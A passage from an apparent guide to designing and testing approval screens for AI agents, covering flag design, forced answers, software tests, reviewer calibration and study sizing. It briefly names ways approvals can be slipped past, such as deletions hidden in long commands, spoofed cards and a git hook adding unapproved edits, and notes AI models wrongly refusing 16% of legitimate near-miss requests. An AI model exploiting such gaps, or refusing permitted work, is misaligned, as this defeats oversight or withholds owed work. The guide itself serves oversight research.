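The line labelled "NEW" compares the request with Mina's earlier ones. A host program can make several such comparisons without a language model. It can check, for example, whether an action is the first to use a tool, reaches a new recipient, changes something outside the usual folder, or costs far more than earlier payments. Having 41 similar approvals to compare against makes an unusual request easy to identify.

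Unusual actions are often harmless, however. Almost everything is new on the first day of a project, and people will learn to ignore the mark if every request has one. The host program could mark at most one item per card and leave most cards unmarked. Leaving a harmful action unmarked because it resembles an earlier one is more dangerous than marking a harmless one. Uploading a different file to the same website tomorrow would no longer count as new, even if that file contained the members' bank details. People may assume an unmarked card is safe, so actions that send or destroy something need their own label, however often they occur.

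Changing the appearance of the card, as Anderson and colleagues did, should slow habituation. It also creates a problem that their warnings didn't have, because people use approval cards as tools. If the buttons move, someone who means to refuse may approve by mistake. If genuine requests have no fixed look, a web page can imitate one more easily. It is safer to keep the frame and buttons in place and change only the part that contains the unusual fact.

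Designers also need to measure what people do, since marking an item can make people feel better informed without changing their decisions. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks using a browser extension that flagged worrying replies. Nearly all said it made them more aware of possible harms, but the changes in their trust and behaviour were mixed.

### When to require an active answer

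Mina has to answer the question at the bottom of her card about what she wants before she can continue, so clicking "Continue" out of habit does nothing. If she chooses "Only the cast", her answer contradicts the upload, so the host program stops the upload and tells the agent why.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this general idea in *To Trust or to Think*. In an experiment with 199 people, an AI gave advice about replacing ingredients in meals, some of it wrong. One version made people decide for themselves before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often in these versions than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation.

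People liked the most effective versions least. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing an answer may help least with reviewers who are already inclined to click through. The task involved advice about food rather than permission for an action, and participants were not answering dozens of requests a day.

If a question takes ten seconds to answer, asking it with all 60 requests adds ten minutes a day, while asking it with only three adds half a minute. People also learn the answers. After a week of uploads, Mina would know that choosing "Anyone with the link" lets the agent carry on. A fixed question such as "Type DELETE to confirm" has this weakness from the start, since the answer is the same whatever the agent is about to delete. Questions about the particular action stay useful for longer, but someone has to write a template for each kind of action,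 and a poor one can confuse people who had understood the request.

A host program should therefore require an answer only for actions that are hard to undo and that it can describe well enough to ask a sensible question. For easily reversed actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user has cancelled. This interrupts people less, but it treats silence as permission, even when the user has left the room. It would suit renaming a file but not Mina's upload. If nobody answers a request like hers, the agent should wait, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, and the card should tell her that it will.

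## Testing whether reviewers get an accurate picture

Nobody has tried Mina's card on real users, so the claim that it would make her think before publishing the cast list is only a guess. The card could fail because the host program puts something false or incomplete on it, or because people misread it even when it is right. It makes sense to test the software first, because if people approve a bad request on a faulty card, nobody can tell whether the card or the reader was at fault.

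### Testing the software

The first step is to run a set of awkward actions through the host program and check the screen that appears. Unlike Zed's tests for long commands, these checks have to look at the finished card, in narrow windows and at large font sizes too. Many good test cases come from faults that products have already had:

| Test action | The card passes if |
|---|---|
| A 50-line command that deletes a folder on the last line | It shows the deletion, or refuses approval until the user opens the whole command |
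| Two commands joined by `&&` | It shows both commands and the `&&` |
| A file name with an invisible character | It marks the character |
| A command that the reviewer edits before approving | The edited command runs |
| A payment whose amount changes after approval | The payment stops and a new request appears |
| A script that also deletes a file | It lists the deletion or marks the effects as unknown |

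A list like this covers only the faults someone has thought of. A property test can find others because it generates thousands of random actions and checks that one rule holds for all of them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses a property test to check that two different actions never produce the same card.

For example, the test could generate an email to four people, change the fourth address, and compare the cards for the two versions. If both cards read "To: Ana and 3 others", the design fails. The test has to compare pictures of the cards, because a command with an invisible character can look exactly like one without it. It also has to ignore the request number and any fingerprint, because these differ on every card and would make every pair pass.

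A card can pass this test and still be hard to read. A program could distinguish the two transactions in the Bybit theft, but a person could easily confuse them.

The host program should also store a picture of each card next to a record of what ran and its effects. A separate tool should record the effects, because the component that built the card may miss the same ones in both places. Comparing the card with the record gives three counts: effects the card left out, effects it listed that didn't happen, and effects it marked as unknown. The third count matters because a card that marks everything as unknown, as Weng's prototype nearly did, contains no false statements.

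Running each action once is not enough to test whether its approval request is accurate. Wang had Claude Code run an approved `git commit`, which saves changes to a project's history. The project contained a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit to a notes file that the approval didn't cover. Wang set up the project to provoke this, so the rate doesn't show how often it happens elsewhere. But a tester who ran the command only once would probably have missed the fault. Five runs would reveal a fault this common about 95% of the time. A fault that occurs in one run in ten has about a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

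### Asking people what will happen

Once the card is accurate, participants can use it to judge a mix of acceptable and bad requests. For each request, participants should first answer a question about what will happen, such as "Who will be able to read this file?" They then approve or refuse the request and estimate how likely their decision is to be right, from 0 to 100%. The software records how long the decision took.

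The first question shows whether a reviewer understood the card or made a reasonable decision by luck. Someone who refuses Mina's upload because they distrust all websites has decided reasonably without understanding the card, and would also refuse an upload that the theatre group needs. Reviewers must answer the question before they decide, because afterwards they may give whatever answer makes their decision look sensible.

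However, the question makes people read more carefully than they normally would, so a separate group should make the same decisions without it. If that group approves more bad requests, the question was helping people catch them, and the results with the question overstate how well people normally review requests.

Reviewers' confidence ratings can't replace the other measures. In the programming tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's code sometimes contained a fault that the visible checks didn't catch. People failed to fix 43 of the 71 faults, and in 34 of those 43 cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

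Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. They probably spent some of the extra five minutes on the repair itself rather than on checking.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was a better way to tell whether they had fixed the fault than asking how confident they were. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they didn't. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's attempts, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time or run more checks than others. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure, so a test of approval cards can probably omit them.

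### Why one approval rate is not enough

Hossain and colleagues use the unsafe approval rate, the share of bad requests that people approve, as their main measure. A reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score of 0%, but the agent can't do any work. The legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable requests that people approve, reveals the problem because it is also 0% for this reviewer.

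Subtracting the approval rate for unsafe requests from the approval rate for legitimate ones gives a rough measure of how well people tell the two apart. The difference is zero for someone who approves or refuses everything. In Hossain and colleagues' study, it was about 37 percentage points with the short description, 55 with the chronological log and 62 with the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it depends on how many requests are bad. In that study, half were bad, and people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the ledger and 77.5% with the log. If only one request in 100 were bad, and people still approved the same share of good requests and the same share of bad ones, accuracy would be higher with the log (87.3%) than with the ledger (85.7%). The log scores higher whenever fewer than one request in six is bad. With one bad request in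 100, someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

The legitimate approval rate also means little if the acceptable requests are obviously harmless. Some should be near misses, such as an email to an outside address that the user did ask the agent to contact. When Kodathala and colleagues tested language models as reviewers with their card, the models refused 16% of the near misses, mostly because the test material contained placeholders. People could also refuse a request because an invented company name looks fake, so a pilot should ask them why they refused.

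The time measured should include everything the design requires the user to do. In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance answered fewer requests than people who approved every action (10.9 on average, compared with 18), but their total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time they spent setting the rules.

### Scoring confidence

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, they should be right nine times out of ten when they say they are 90% sure. The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy in one number. It is the average, over all decisions, of the squared difference between the stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the decision was right, 0 if it was wrong). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25.

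Suppose two reviewers make the same four decisions, three of them right:

| Decision | Ana's confidence | Ana's penalty | Ben's confidence | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Right | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Right | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Wrong | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.21** | | **0.10** |

Ben scores better because he was less sure about the decision he got wrong. This matters because someone who has doubts may ask a colleague before approving.

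The score also improves when people are right more often. In Hossain and colleagues' study, it was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. Both groups did only slightly better than if everyone had stated their group's overall accuracy every time (77.5% with the log and 80.8% with the ledger), which would have given scores of 0.174 and 0.155. Most of the ledger's advantage therefore comes from more right decisions.

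When bad requests are rare, the average score mostly reflects the acceptable ones and can hide reviewers' overconfidence about the bad ones. Scoring the bad requests separately avoids this.

### Making bad requests rare

The even mix in Hossain and colleagues' study is convenient because every participant judges several bad requests, but it also keeps people more alert than they would be at work. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, by Wolfe and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

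*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It measured sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from other things, separately from criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence (a standardised shift of 1.80, where 0.8 usually counts as large), but their sensitivity did not reliably change.

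People may approve more requests, both good and bad, when bad ones are rare, as they would be in actual use. If so, a test with equal numbers of each will underestimate how often reviewers approve both kinds. A reviewer in actual use could understand a request perfectly well and still need stronger evidence to refuse it than they did in the test.

The effect may be smaller than Caruso and colleagues' average suggests, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data. Searching a picture also differs from reading a card. Sorting email is closer to reviewing approvals. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had three groups sort messages, of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review that describes the experiment, concludes that attackers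 have the advantage when attacks are infrequent.

Hiring experienced reviewers probably won't solve the problem. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed rare targets.

The safest course is to make bad requests rare in the test itself, because telling participants that they are rare and then showing them many isn't enough. In an experiment by Lau and Huang, described in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, the error rate followed the true share of targets, not the share that people were told to expect. The participants may not have believed what they were told, though, and other research suggests that expectations matter too.

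Participants also shouldn't learn after each decision whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback made the shift larger, probably because it keeps confirming that targets are rare. People who approve an agent's actions seldom get such feedback.

The order of requests can also distort the results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that an obviously bad request can make people check the next one more closely than usual.

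Sessions need to be long because reviewers' attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Bad requests should appear at random points in the session.

Any remedy needs to be tested for its effect on the approval rates of both bad and acceptable requests. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. The equivalent for approvals would be a design that leads people to refuse more bad requests but also more acceptable ones.

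### Real users and fair comparisons

Participants should resemble the people who will use the product, because a card that works for a company's own engineers may not work for Mina. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%.

People also behave differently when nothing is at stake. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested a security warning in a role-play and then with realistic phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link. The warning helped more in the role-play. Among people who opened the realistic email, 37.2% clicked the link when they saw the warning and 48.9% when they didn't.

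Where possible, people should test the card during their own work. They can agree beforehand to a study of the software without being told which requests are fake. To keep this safe, the host program can replace the text of a harmless request, as Anthropic did.

If the test has to use an invented scenario, participants can at least rate how realistic it was. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) asked participants how familiar the email program felt, how realistic the scenario was, and whether the session resembled handling their own email.

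That study also shows why a test needs several kinds of bad request. One of its four phishing emails fooled 30% of people and another fooled 88%. Both designs should be tested on the same set of requests, because a design tested on easier ones will look better than it is.

A test of layout also has to give both designs the same facts, as Hossain and colleagues did with their log and ledger. If the new card adds a list of recipients and moves the buttons, nobody can tell which change helped. A product team that only wants to know whether the new card is better overall can change everything at once.

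### Testing with wrong summaries

A reviewer who reads a correct summary and makes the right decision may have checked the action or just believed the summary. The only way to tell is to test reviewers with a wrong summary. A study of medical records shows how such a test could work.

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed people doctors' notes with summaries written by GPT-4. Some summaries contained real errors by the model. In one version, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Each question had five options, and participants had to choose every correct one, so a guess had about a 3% chance of being right.

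When the summary was wrong, people answered 12.5% of questions correctly without the links and 70% with them. Without links, most people failed to resolve the conflict even though they had the note. When the summary was right, the links raised correct answers from 75% to 90%, which could be due to chance. Only 20 people completed the study, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap for wrong summaries.

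The questions also made the errors easier to find by pointing people towards the subject of the mistake, which an approval request doesn't do. In the choir's case, nobody would ask the secretary whether the login refactor had changed who could see the member list.

To test approvals, researchers could prepare three versions of each request, with a correct summary, a wrong summary or no summary, and show each participant one version. If people approve the choir's changes 30% of the time with no summary and 60% of the time with a summary that leaves out the member list, that summary has doubled the unsafe approval rate. The test also needs wrong summaries of acceptable requests, because a summary that describes a nonexistent danger can lead people to refuse useful work.

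The wrong summaries should contain mistakes that models really make, including omissions and misleading emphasis. They should be a small minority, or participants will learn to distrust every summary. Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants which summaries were wrong.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether the ledger really leads to fewer unsafe approvals than the log. Hossain and colleagues' rates of 32.5% and 24.2% provide a starting point. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. They also usually work at the 5% level, which means that if there is no difference, the test will wrongly report one only one time in twenty. These choices supply the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the decisions needed per design:

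```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

  = 7.84 × [0.325 × 0.675 + 0.242 × 0.758] / 0.083²

  ≈ 460
```

This total counts only decisions about bad requests and assumes that they are independent. Six decisions by one person are not independent, because a careless person will tend to be careless in all of them. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the team has to multiply the total by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.5. It then needs about 690 decisions per design, or 115 people making six each. The 0.1 is a guess that a pilot should check, because a correlation of 0.3 would raise the number of people to 192.

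The published study had 120 such decisions per design, from 20 people. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, these give about as much information as 80 independent ones. A study of that size would detect a real drop in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2% only about one time in five. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the ledger would have had to cut unsafe approvals to about 14%.

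Small studies are a wider problem in security research. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) found that about half of the statistical tests it examined had 80% power to detect a medium-sized effect, but that true effects were probably closer to small. The drop in this example is small by the same conventions. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) examined 431 statistical results from 146 studies and concluded that most of the positive results were probably false. That conclusion depends on assumptions about how often researchers' hypotheses are true, but it is a good reason to publish the main measures and analysis plan before collecting data, as Yan did.

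The test takes much longer when bad requests are rare. If one request in 50 is bad, a participant has to answer 300 requests to see six bad ones, which takes nearly three hours at the ledger's median of 33 seconds per request. Showing each person 50 requests, one of them bad, is more practical and takes about half an hour. The test then needs about 460 people per design, but it needs no allowance for correlation between one person's decisions, because each person makes only one decision about a bad request. Anthropic's experiment, with 1,053 testers, was large enough to compare two designs this way.

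The team should also check that the new design doesn't lead people to refuse too many acceptable requests. If the true approval rate for these requests is 87.5% with both designs, the team would need about 690 independent decisions per design to rule out a drop of more than five percentage points. With 49 acceptable requests per person, 460 people are more than enough, even after allowing for correlation between decisions by the same person.

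A small team that can't recruit 920 people can still run the software tests and watch a few users work through the card. If three of the first five users think "Anyone with the link" means only the cast, the team can change the wording without a significance test.
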